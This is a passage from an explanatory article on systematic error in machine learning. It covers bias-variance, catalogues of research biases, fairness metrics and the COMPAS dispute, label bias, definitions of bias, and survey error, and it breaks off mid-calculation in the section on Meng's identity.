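# Systematic Error in Machine Learning: Where It Enters the Pipeline, Why Fairness Metrics Miss Much of It, and How to Trace and Repair It

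## What systematic error is and where a pipeline can introduce it

Systematic error pushes results in one consistent direction, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. Random error scatters results around the right value and shrinks as the sample grows. The distinction matters in machine learning, where a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. These programs often learn from very large collections of examples, which reduce random error but not systematic error.

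Banks use machine learning to screen loan applications, hospitals use it to read X-rays, and chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. Each of these systems depends on a sequence of steps, called a pipeline, that runs from choosing what to predict to using the finished model. People make decisions at every step, and any of those decisions can introduce a systematic error that later steps carry forward. The traditional word for such an error is "bias", but that word has several other meanings, some of which conflict.

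### A scale that reads 2 kg too high

Suppose a bathroom scale always adds 2 kg. Someone who weighs exactly 70 kg sees 72.4, then 71.7, then 72.1, because posture and friction in the mechanism vary a little each time. Say the readings have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.5 kg. The average of *n* weighings then has a standard deviation of 0.5 kg divided by the square root of *n*, which is only 5 grams for 10,000 weighings. But that average will still be about 72 kg, which is 2 kg too high.

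No one can detect the fault from the 10,000 readings alone, because they cluster as tightly as those of a good scale. Finding the 2 kg error requires information from outside the readings, such as the known mass of a brass weight. The faulty scale can still give some correct answers, such as how much weight the person lost between March and June, because subtracting one reading from the other cancels the error.

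Statisticians write the systematic part of the error as

bias = E[estimate] − truth

where E[estimate], the expected value, is the average that the estimate would have over endless repetitions of the same procedure. For one weighing, or for the average of many, the bias is 72 − 70 = 2 kg. The scatter has its own measure, the variance, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and its expected value. For one weighing that is 0.5² = 0.25. The two combine in a simple way:

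mean squared error = bias² + variance

This is because each error is the sum of two differences, the estimate minus its expected value and the expected value minus the truth. The first averages to zero and the second is fixed, so when we square the sum and average it, the cross term vanishes and only the two squared terms remain.

A second scale has no offset, but its readings vary with a standard deviation of 3 kg.

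| Weighings averaged | Mean squared error, scale that adds 2 kg | Mean squared error, wobbly scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.125 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.083 | 3 |
| 100 | 4.0025 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 4.000025 | 0.0009 |

For one or two weighings, the biased scale is more accurate. Statisticians sometimes deliberately choose a slightly biased estimator for this reason, since accepting a small bias can greatly reduce variance. From the third weighing on, the wobbly scale is more accurate, and its advantage keeps growing. Likewise, as a dataset gets large, the variance falls toward zero, and any bias in the procedure makes up nearly all of the remaining error.

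### What "bias" meant before 1996

The word "bias" did not originally suggest a fault. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces it to an Old French word for a slant, which people applied to cloth cut on the diagonal. It came into English through the game of bowls, where it meant the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. Ghosh and Wilson write that the idea of bias as something bad in statistics possibly came from Ronald Fisher, who set out much of the field's modern vocabulary in the early 1920s. In that usage, bias is the drift of an estimate away from the true value.

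Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease and often have to observe people rather than experiment on them, wanted to know where systematic error enters a study. In *Bias in Analytic Research*, Sackett (1979) defined bias as any process, at any stage of inference, that tends to produce results differing systematically from the truth. He catalogued 56 biases across seven stages of research: reading up on the field, choosing the sample, carrying out the experimental treatment, measuring, analysing, interpreting and publishing. Sampling and measurement account for 35 of them, including "instrument bias", a defect in calibration like that of the bathroom scale described earlier.

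Other sources of error are much harder to spot. Researchers who study hospital patients can find a link between two unrelated diseases because of who gets admitted. Berkson described the mechanism in 1946, and Sackett reported one of the first empirical tests of it, which used household interviews with 2,784 people. Among everyone interviewed, people with respiratory disease were hardly more likely than others to have disease of the bones and organs of movement (odds ratio 1.06). Among the 257 who had been in hospital during the previous six months, the odds ratio was 4.06. It was higher because people with both conditions were more likely to have been in hospital. Five of those 17 people had been, or 29 per cent, against 7 to 10 per cent of everyone else. With only five such people, chance probably explains part of the gap. But interviewing more hospital patients would only give a more precise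 ratio for hospital patients, and the question was about people in general.

The catalogues kept growing. Bernard Choi and Anita Pak described 109 biases and distinguished systematic errors, which reduce the validity of an estimate, from random errors, which reduce its precision. Choi and Pak (2005), in *A Catalog of Biases in Questionnaires*, listed another 48 that affect questionnaires. *Science mapping analysis characterizes 235 biases in biomedical research* (2010) covers more than 17 million PubMed records, and only forty of its 235 terms appeared in the title or abstract of more than a hundred articles each. Aronson (2025), in *When I use a word... Lists of biases and a catalogue*, puts the combined total of the published lists at about 150, while the catalogue that Oxford researchers maintain in Sackett's honour has 67 entries so far. These totals probably depend more on how finely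 each author divides the subject than on how many kinds of error exist. Classifying biases by the stage at which they arise has held up better. Delgado-Rodríguez and Llorca (2004) combined this classification with the statistical definition of bias, under which an estimate is biased when its expected value differs from the truth in the target population.

Machine learning researchers had meanwhile given the word "bias" a meaning that doesn't imply error. Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 paper on how learning programs might select their biases, start from Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which describes a bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than strict consistency with the examples. This is usually called inductive bias.

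No program can learn anything general without an inductive bias. Suppose a bank knows whether each applicant has a job, owns a home and has borrowed before. These three yes-or-no facts make eight kinds of applicant. Past records cover five of them, and within each of those five, either everyone repaid or everyone defaulted. A rule that fits these records perfectly can predict either outcome for each of the three remaining kinds, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different rules fit equally well. For any applicant of an unseen kind, four of those rules predict repayment and four predict default. Choosing among the rules therefore takes something beyond the records, such as a preference for the simplest rule or an assumption that similar applicants behave alike. This is the inductive bias, and it can cause a systematic error where the assumption is false. For example, a program that fits only straight lines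 will get a curved relationship wrong in the same places however many data points it is given.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum added a moral condition in 1996, writing about computer systems in general. In the definition that Ghosh and Wilson quote, biased systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some individuals or groups in favour of others. The definition requires both conditions. A scale that adds 2 kg to everyone's weight is not biased in this sense, because it puts nobody at a disadvantage relative to others. A clerk who turns down one applicant on a whim acts unfairly, but not systematically. Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biases by origin, into those that exist in society before anyone builds the system, those that come from technical choices, and those that emerge once people use it.

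### One loan model, step by step

Suppose the bank wants a model that estimates how likely each applicant is to fall into serious difficulty with a loan. It must first decide exactly what to predict. The bank wants to know whether the applicant can afford the debt, which is the *construct*. No database records that, so the bank uses its payment histories to define a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct. Here the proxy is falling at least 90 days behind within two years. A borrower who keeps up with payments by going without heating then counts as a success. Surveys can have the same problem. Choi and Pak give an example in which 96 per cent of respondents thought it a good idea for everyone to have regular chest X-rays, but 54 per cent had ever had one themselves. Both figures may be accurate, but the first measures opinion and the second measures behaviour, and an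 investigator who needs one can be misled by using the other.

Next the bank gathers examples. Its *target population*, the people it means to serve, is all its future applicants. Its *development sample*, the cases it can collect, is the 50,000 loans it made over the past five years. Applicants it refused are missing, since nobody can observe whether they would have repaid. As in Berkson's hospital, selection determines who appears in the records. Adding another 50,000 loans from the same archive would reduce random error but not the systematic error caused by this selection.

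Each example also needs a *label*, the answer that the model will learn to reproduce. Here a short program can assign it from the payment records, while in a diagnosis model a doctor might assign it by looking at an image. Either way, people's habits can bias the labels. If the staff at one branch usually renegotiate late loans on day 80, that branch's customers will look safer than they are.

Preparing the data involves choices that can introduce error. Analysts remove faulty records, decide how to handle missing values, choose which facts to give the model, and set some of the loans aside for testing. Discarding every application with no stated salary could remove most of the self-employed. Keeping a column for reminder letters would cause a different problem, because the letters went out only after borrowers had fallen behind. The model's predictions would depend on that column during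 development, but the column would be empty for new applicants. This is *leakage*, in which a model is developed with information that would not exist in real use.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The team's choice of algorithm brings an inductive bias with it. The algorithm cannot distinguish regularities that will last from those that won't. If the bank used an old version of its application form only during a recession, the form's version number will predict default well in the archive but will not help predict it next year. Such a feature is called a *shortcut*.

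Then the team evaluates the model on the loans it set aside, comparing each prediction with a *reference answer*. This often can't catch the earlier mistakes, because the test loans were selected and labelled in the same way as the training loans. A good score shows only that the model agrees with the archive, which may itself be wrong. The choice of score can also mislead. If nine loans in ten go well, a model that predicts success for everybody is right 90 per cent of the time but identifies none of the loans that go badly.

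Finally, the bank starts using the model. Someone sets the risk level above which the bank refuses a loan, and loan officers follow or overrule the model's advice. Meanwhile, conditions change from those recorded in the archive. Interest rates may rise, for example, and borrowers who would once have kept up with their payments no longer can. Such a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a *distribution shift*. The bank's decisions also determine which loans enter the next archive, which can create a *feedback loop*. If the model wrongly marks some kind of applicant as risky, the bank stops lending to them and gets no new loan records that could reveal the error.

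### The epidemiologists' list, adapted to machine learning

*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) adapts medical research's stage-by-stage catalogues of bias, above all Choi and Pak's, to machine learning. It gives more space to data, adds a stage for the model, and lists over forty possible sources of systematic error under six stages of a research project.

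| Stage | What researchers do in it | One of the sources of error listed there |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Study earlier papers, code and projects | Citing only work that supports one's own position |
| Data collection | Gather, measure and label examples | A map of litter photographs drew mostly on British volunteers, because its app was at first only in English |
| Data analysis | Clean and explore the data, select features | Blaming coffee for heart disease when coffee drinkers also smoke more |
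| Model selection and training | Choose, fit and validate a model | Judging a model by overall accuracy when one answer is far more common |
| Interpretation of results | Compare results and draw conclusions | Taking a correlation for a cause |
| Publication | Share results, code and methods | Reviewers marking down a paper that another venue turned down |

The list is useful as a checklist, but some entries don't fit the survey's own definition of bias. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski adopt the definition on which a larger sample cannot reduce bias, yet they include "sample size bias", the problems caused by having too few examples. Those problems are mostly random error, and the standard remedy is more data. Sackett's catalogue has a similarly misplaced entry, "wrong sample size bias". The survey also includes "spectral bias", the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth patterns before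 jagged ones. This is an inductive bias that does harm in some tasks and may well help in others, whereas the list is supposed to contain only errors to avoid.

The six stages also describe a study that ends in publication, whereas a bank's model is used for most of its life after that point. The survey puts evaluation and deployment under model selection and training, while Harini Suresh and John Guttag's scheme of seven sources of harm follows the life cycle of a working system. To find a fault in such a system, it makes sense to treat training, evaluation and use as separate steps, because the evidence for a fault differs at each one.

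Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski wrote the survey partly because they thought research on bias in machine learning had come to mean research on fairness. They hold that a real difference between populations, correctly measured, is not bias, however unfair it may be to the people concerned. Their definition counts some cases as bias that Friedman and Nissenbaum's does not, and vice versa. A loan model that overstates every applicant's risk by five percentage points has a systematic error, though it need not favour one group over another. If a model correctly predicts more missed payments among people whom employers discriminate against, it has no such error, but many people would still call its refusals unfair.

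## What fairness metrics measure and what they leave out

To check whether a model treats one group of people worse than another, researchers usually calculate a fairness metric, a number that compares the model's outputs or error rates between groups. Most of the many proposed metrics belong to three families. For a model that flags some people as risky, where the team later learns how each case turned out, the families differ mainly in which people they count.

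| Criterion | Share that must be equal across groups | Counted among |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | People the model flags | Everyone |
| Equal error rates | People the model flags (false positive rate, FPR) | Those for whom the outcome did not occur |
| | People the model does not flag (false negative rate, FNR) | Those for whom the outcome did occur |
| Predictive parity | People for whom the outcome occurred (positive predictive value, PPV) | Those the model flags |

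A model's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, or 1 − the false negative rate (FNR). In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2024) suggest matching the fairness criterion to the decision. They think demographic parity suits emergency payments to every citizen, and predictive parity suits advertising, where overall accuracy is the main aim. Equal error rates, in their view, suit decisions in which a mistake does serious harm, such as whether to release someone before trial.

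### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known disagreement over these criteria is about a pre-trial tool. COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, on a scale from 1 to 10. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, matched the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

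| | Black, new arrest | Black, no new arrest | White, new arrest | White, no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 or more | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Score of 4 or less | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |

The reporters focused on people with no new arrest. COMPAS had given a score of 5 or more to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants in this group (44.85 per cent) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23.45 per cent). The opposite mistake was more common among white defendants. Among those who did have a new arrest, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

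Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied with different percentages from the same table. Among defendants with a score of 5 or more, 37 per cent of Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41 per cent of white defendants (349 of 854) had no new arrest. ProPublica had already published the percentages who did have a new arrest, 63 and 59 per cent.

Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. ProPublica's figures show how likely the program is to flag a defendant who will stay out of trouble, which is what such a defendant wants to know. A judge with a flagged defendant in court wants to know how often flags turn out to be right, and Northpointe's figures show that.

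Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski misread this exchange. They write that Northpointe's researchers showed ProPublica's results to be wrong, and later use the ProPublica analysis as an example of flawed work that people keep citing. They also wrongly call the episode a case of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling subgroups reverses a relationship found within each one. For instance, a hospital can have better survival rates than its rival for both mild and severe cases, yet a worse overall rate because more of its cases are severe. In this exchange, both sides kept Black and white defendants separate throughout and divided the same 805 and 349 people by different totals.

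### Why the criteria conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity in 2017 that explains how the two sides could both be right. With *p* for the base rate, the share of a group for whom the outcome really occurs, it reads:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* have a new arrest, and the score flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are on average (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing this number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate.

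In ProPublica's data, the base rate is 51.4 per cent for Black defendants and 39.4 per cent for white defendants. The identity gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants. These results match the false positive rates ProPublica reported.

If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups, at the overall figures of 61 and 37 per cent, its false positive rates would still have been about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants, because the base rates differ. Northpointe could have lowered the rate for Black defendants to 23.45 per cent while holding their PPV at 63 per cent, but the score would then have missed 62 per cent of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, instead of 28 per cent. When base rates differ, a useful score can satisfy both predictive parity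 and equal error rates only if its flags are never wrong.

A gap in false positive rates between groups doesn't prove that a risk score is inaccurate for anyone. Suppose every defendant has either a 20 or a 60 per cent risk of reoffending, the score is correct for each of them, and the court flags everyone at 60 per cent as high risk. Group A has 500 people at each level. Group B has 200 people at 60 per cent and 800 at 20 per cent. In group A the court flags 200 of the 600 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 33 per cent. In group B it flags 80 of 720, or 11 per cent. The score is accurate and the court applies the same rule to everyone, but the false positive rate is three times as high in group A.

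The same numbers could also arise if the police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct. A score can then match the arrest records perfectly while overstating how much crime those people commit. A fairness metric shows that a difference exists, but finding the cause requires information about how the records were made.

In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) at Facebook measured the share of true cases among people whose scores fell right at the cut-off. If that share is 30 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B, the company is acting on weaker evidence against members of group A. In the court example, by contrast, the cut-off means the same thing for both groups. The check still depends on knowing which cases are true.

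ProPublica's data file also contained a processing error that raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The file left out people screened too recently for two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. Because this error is systematic, a larger file built in the same way would also have contained it.

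Correcting for the excess reoffenders in the file hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. The PPV does change, because its calculation includes both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. If the error rates stay the same, lowering the base rate to 36.2 per cent reduces the overall PPV from 61 to about 52 per cent. The fault in ProPublica's data therefore affected the kind of figure Northpointe relied on much more than the kind ProPublica emphasised.

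### Equal error rates on faulty records

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute checked the score against arrests, which are an imperfect proxy for crime because many people who commit crimes are never caught. Bakalar and colleagues point out that the usual fairness metrics are calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. They write that fairness researchers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

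A made-up medical example shows how much fairness metrics can miss. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a disease. Doctors have recorded 180 of the cases in group A but only 100 in group B, and no false cases in either group. A model trained on these records reproduces them perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Cases in the records, all flagged by the model | 180 | 100 |
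| Sensitivity measured against the records | 100% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 50% |

Measured against the recorded labels, the model makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equal error rates and predictive parity. But it actually misses 20 sick people in group A and 100 in group B. It fails demographic parity because it flags 18 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B. It would fail in the same way if the disease were less common in group B, so we can't tell from this failure whether group B has less disease or more missed cases.

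Now suppose the doctors miss half the cases in both groups. The model flags 100 people in each group and satisfies every parity metric. This time even perfect reference answers would not reveal a gap, because the true sensitivity is 50 per cent in both groups. The model still misses 200 of the 400 sick people. Comparing the groups cannot reveal an error that affects both equally.

Some fairness criteria withstand faulty labels better than others. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, studied a firm that accepts or rejects applicants by score, after earlier staff had wrongly labelled some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. They proved that if the firm uses these labels to enforce demographic parity or equal true positive rates, its decisions also satisfy that criterion under the correct labels. The same does not generally hold for equal false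 positive rates.

For example, suppose the group has 500 qualified and 500 unqualified applicants, and the firm accepts 80 per cent of the qualified and 20 per cent of the unqualified. Earlier staff picked 100 of the qualified applicants at random and labelled them unqualified. The firm accepts 320 of the 400 still labelled qualified, which is the correct 80 per cent. But the 600 labelled unqualified now include 100 qualified applicants. The firm accepts 80 of those and 100 of the truly unqualified, so its measured false positive rate is 30 per cent, although the true rate is 20. If the firm then tightens the rule for this group to match another group's 20 per cent, it rejects more qualified people from the group that the mislabelling had already harmed.

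This result depends on the assumption in Liao and Naghizadeh's model that the chance of staff mislabelling a qualified person does not depend on that person's score, which makes the correctly labelled people a representative sample of all qualified people. The assumption fails in the disease example, where the model's sensitivity looked perfect because it had learned which cases doctors tend to record. Nobody can tell from the labels alone whether the assumption holds.

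Liao and Naghizadeh also found that a fairness constraint sometimes increases the firm's expected profit when the training data are biased. Without a constraint, the faulty labels lead the firm to require too high a score from the disadvantaged group and turn away good customers. A constraint can partly correct that mistake. The trade-off often described between fairness and accuracy assumes that the firm measures accuracy against correct labels.

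### Groups that nobody compared

A fairness metric covers only the groups someone chose to compare. The COMPAS dispute was about race, but ProPublica also compared women and men. It estimated that 47.5 per cent of women with a high-risk score (8 to 10) reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. A judge who read the high-risk label the same way for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

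Comparing error rates by race and then by sex can miss differences between groups defined by both. Suppose a model's error rate is 30 per cent for Black women and white men, and 10 per cent for Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 20 per cent for Black people, white people, women and men alike. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. Checking every combination is rarely practical because the groups soon become too small for reliable estimates.

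Convenience also affects which groups researchers study. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers and found that 151 dealt with gender bias, 138 of which treated gender as binary. Researchers commonly justified this by pointing to existing datasets with gender labels. Race or ethnicity appeared in 57 papers and religion in 36. Only a few papers covered matters such as caste, stuttering or lesser-known dialects.

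### Has research on bias become too narrow?

The disease example supports part of Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski's complaint that machine learning researchers have concentrated on fairness and neglected systematic error. A team that checked only for parity between the groups would approve a model that misses half the sick. They also argue that a bias is hard to reduce without knowing its cause, which parity metrics alone do not identify.

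Ghosh and Wilson examined similar research and found it too technical. Of the 189 papers they reviewed, 155 gave no working definition of bias. In 61 of these, the researchers offered examples instead, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is a man. In the other 94, bias was whatever a formula measured. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had made a similar criticism of language research in 2020, after reading 146 papers, and urged researchers to say what they meant by "bias". Ghosh and Wilson found only three later papers that gave a definition explicitly in response.

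One formula measures gender bias in image search as the normalised difference between the number of pictures of men and of women. A search for "nurse" that returns equal numbers scores zero. But in many countries most nurses are women, so this result would mislead someone who wanted an accurate picture of the profession. The formula's designers may have had good reasons for preferring equal numbers, such as not wanting to discourage men from nursing. The definition should include those reasons so that readers can tell what a score of zero achieves.

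Both complaints can apply to the same paper. A paper can be entirely about social groups and still only measure the difference between them, without explaining how it arose or whom it harms. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski object that such a paper leaves out the cause, while Ghosh and Wilson object that it doesn't address the harm.

How narrow the field looks also depends on how someone searches it. Ghosh and Wilson deliberately left out papers on biases unrelated to human identity, such as a language model's tendency to choose an answer because of its position in a list, so their collection can't show whether researchers have forgotten other kinds of systematic error. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*. They found 6,520 papers published after 2000 by searching for "bias" together with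 AI terms, then used a program to sort the abstracts into topics by the words that occur together.

One analysis grouped AI research on bias into 18 topics: five on algorithms, four on data, six on particular applications, and three on social and ethical questions. Some researchers treat bias as a technical matter of how well a system performs, or even as a setting to tune, while others treat it as a social problem that technical work alone can't solve. The older technical meanings have clearly survived. However, the number of topics doesn't show how many papers use each meaning, and a program that groups words can't always identify which meaning an author intended. The meaning of "bias" has probably narrowed within fairness research, but not across everything that AI researchers publish about it.

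### When the data are accurate and the result is unjust

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski's rule that a real, correctly measured difference is never bias would exclude historical bias, yet their survey includes it in a list of categories adopted from a review by Cirillo and colleagues. They describe historical bias as arising even when people measure and sample the data perfectly, because the world as it is leads the model to undesirable results.

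Many cases that people call historical bias involve systematic error, once someone asks what the model was supposed to measure. Suppose a firm's managers have promoted men twice as often as equally capable women. The promotion records are accurate, and a model trained on them may predict the managers' future choices very well. But if the firm wants to know who would do the senior job well, promotion is a poor proxy, and the model will systematically underrate women. Using health spending in place of health need causes a similar error. The rule handles these cases well because it leads people to look for a mistake they can correct.

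In other cases, the model's prediction is accurate. If discrimination by employers causes people to miss more loan payments, better measurement would only confirm a model's prediction that they will. People who object when the bank refuses these applicants are objecting to how it uses an accurate forecast, or to the discrimination behind it. The bank could respond by changing its loan terms without changing its estimate of the risk.

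Bakalar and colleagues allow for such objections by examining fairness at three levels: whether a product's goals are fair, whether the rules written for it are fair, and whether people and models carry out those rules equally well for everyone. If the models pass and a concern remains, the team looks at the rules and the goals. In the loan case, the fault would lie in the bank's lending policy or in the wider economy, so improving the model would not fix it.

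Unjust results can come from accurate data even without past discrimination. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. In US census data, 6.8 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people.

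Every name in the school boards' files could have been spelled correctly, so there was no error in the data to repair. Stinson contrasts the case with a university exam where alphabetical order put about 80 students with Z surnames, nearly all of them Asian, in one hall. The same rule was harmless there because the hall was as good as the others and the rule didn't decide who received something scarce.

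Removing a small systematic error can increase the total error if the variance grows as a result. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski also go too far, then, when they write that every systematic error is undesirable and that removing one always improves a system's performance.

### Naming the standard

Another way to settle the argument is to let "bias" keep its many meanings but make people say which one they intend. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or other. The same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may reflect driving there accurately but driving across the United States badly. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8 per cent of American aerospace engineers, a clear deviation from their share of the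 population. Whether that deviation is also morally wrong depends on how it came about and on what a fair distribution of such jobs would be.

This definition clears up much of the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica showed that the score did not have equal error rates, and Northpointe showed that it came much closer to predictive parity. Neither compared the score with the true rate of offending, because nobody had that data. Danks and London think "algorithmic bias" has no single coherent meaning in this case. Anyone who says COMPAS is or isn't biased should therefore say which of these standards they mean.

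The definition is very broad, though. Waters and Honenberger observe that it would make every crime a bias, since a crime deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour. It would also make an athlete's performance biased if it was too poor to earn a place on the team. They prefer the account in the philosopher Thomas Kelly's book *Bias*. Kelly holds that bias is a *systematic* departure from a norm or standard of correctness, and that in typical cases the standard requires some kind of symmetry, such as treating like cases alike. He also distinguishes a critical sense of the word from a neutral one, as when a coin is called biased.

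People who are consistently wrong but favour nobody are a problem for Kelly's account. A reviewer of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* imagines a basketball referee who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, equally often for both teams. The referee departs from the rules systematically, so he is biased on Kelly's account, but the reviewer thinks he is merely incompetent. Kelly admits that similar examples, such as someone who regularly makes the same mistake in long division, count against his account to some extent. He answers that he wants to capture the theoretically important idea, even if it departs from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

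Statisticians would call the referee biased for the same reason that they call a scale biased if it adds 2 kg to everyone's weight. In everyday English, people usually expect a biased referee to favour one side. Both meanings appear in the same papers, which probably explains much of the confusion about AI. Philosophers haven't settled the matter either. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues against a separate neutral sense of the word, and Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies to him and two other critics.

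Waters and Honenberger adapt Kelly's idea to AI by defining bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in context. They distinguish three kinds of bias, in which a model fails to match the world (error bias), treats groups or individual cases differently (inequality bias), or departs from an ideal way of reasoning (process bias). This classification separates the cases discussed above quite well, since the model that misses half the sick people in both groups has an error bias but no inequality bias, and the reverse is true of the accurate loan model.

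Their general definition works less well. To include inaccuracy, they have to treat a mismatch between a model and the world as a broken symmetry, but then a single random mistake counts too. They describe error biases as systematic, but the definition doesn't require them to be. It therefore doesn't distinguish a scale that always adds 2 kg from one whose readings vary randomly, and those two scales need different repairs.

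Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, prefer to call the moral problem "discrimination" rather than "bias". They imagine a school curriculum based on data from every child in the world. There would be no sampling error, yet the curriculum would be unfair to children whose disabilities or circumstances it ignored. They define discrimination as distinguishing between people on irrelevant grounds, but this curriculum is unfair because it fails to distinguish between children when it should. It may also contain an ordinary systematic error, since a plan that suits the average child will misjudge what particular groups of children can learn.

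Whatever terms people use for bias, they need to record the standard they measured it against, because a model may depart from one standard on purpose to meet another. Danks and London describe developers who build a model to allocate healthcare and don't want it to preserve an unjust status quo. The developers might train it on data that reflect the distribution they think is right instead of the present one. The model would then be statistically biased by design and, if the developers had judged well, morally unbiased. But if a hospital that didn't know about this choice later used the model to predict how many patients to expect, its forecasts would be systematically wrong.

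## Collecting the data

A model's development sample rarely matches its target population exactly. Data collectors may be unable to reach some cases, and some of the people they reach decline to take part. An earlier decision can also hide how a case would have turned out. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, it can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. Cameras and scanners can add artifacts unrelated to what they are meant to record.

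Usually nobody knows how much error this causes, because nobody knows the true figure for the whole population. American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination were a rare exception, because health authorities counted the doses.

### A survey with 250,000 answers a week

In early 2021, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook ran the Delphi–Facebook survey, which invited a random selection of active Facebook users to answer questions about COVID-19. About 250,000 Americans did so each week. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared this survey and two others with the count of first vaccine doses kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

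| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a round | 1,000 a round |
| Who could take part | Active Facebook users | Households with a mobile number or email address on file, about 81% of the total | Members of a standing panel recruited by post |
| Main characteristics used to adjust the results | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race | Age, gender, region, education, race, income |
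| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

A survey as large as Delphi–Facebook has a conventional margin of error of only about 0.2 percentage points. The CDC's count was not perfect either, but even if it was off by 5 per cent, the survey's estimate was still 14 to 20 percentage points too high.

Part of the problem was coverage, since people who don't use Facebook could not take part. Another part was self-selection, since people could ignore the invitation. Even after the survey's adjustments, people with no education beyond high school made up 21 per cent of its sample in late March, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Less educated people were also less likely to be vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. Only 21 people in one March round were in this group, but leaving them out would have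 raised the estimate by half a point.

Delphi–Facebook's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, unlike the bathroom scale's constant 2 kg, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. It was not reliable for comparing states either. Its ranking of the states had a correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's in March, rising to 0.78 by May.

Small surveys are not necessarily more accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure.

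### Meng's identity

In 2018, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that shows how such a large survey can be so wrong. In a population of *N* people, let *Y* be 1 for each vaccinated person and 0 for everyone else, and let *R* be 1 for each person whose answer is in the survey and 0 for everyone else. If there are *n* answers, the population average of *R* is *f* = *n/N*.

The survey's estimate is the number of vaccinated respondents divided by *n*, which is the same as average(*RY*)/*f*. Subtracting the true share gives

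error = average(*RY*)/*f* − average(*Y*) = [average(*RY*) − *f* × average(*Y*)]/*f*

The part in square brackets is the covariance of *R* and *Y*, which equals their correlation, ρ, multiplied by their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of *Y*, we get

error = ρ × √(*f*(1 − *f*))/*f* × σ = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

This is exact for any sample, however it was selected. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It measures how strongly being in the sample is correlated with the answer.

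The United States had about 255 million adults, so for 250,000 answers √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) is 31.9. Suppose 60 per cent of adults had received a first dose. Then σ is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, and an error of 17 points requires

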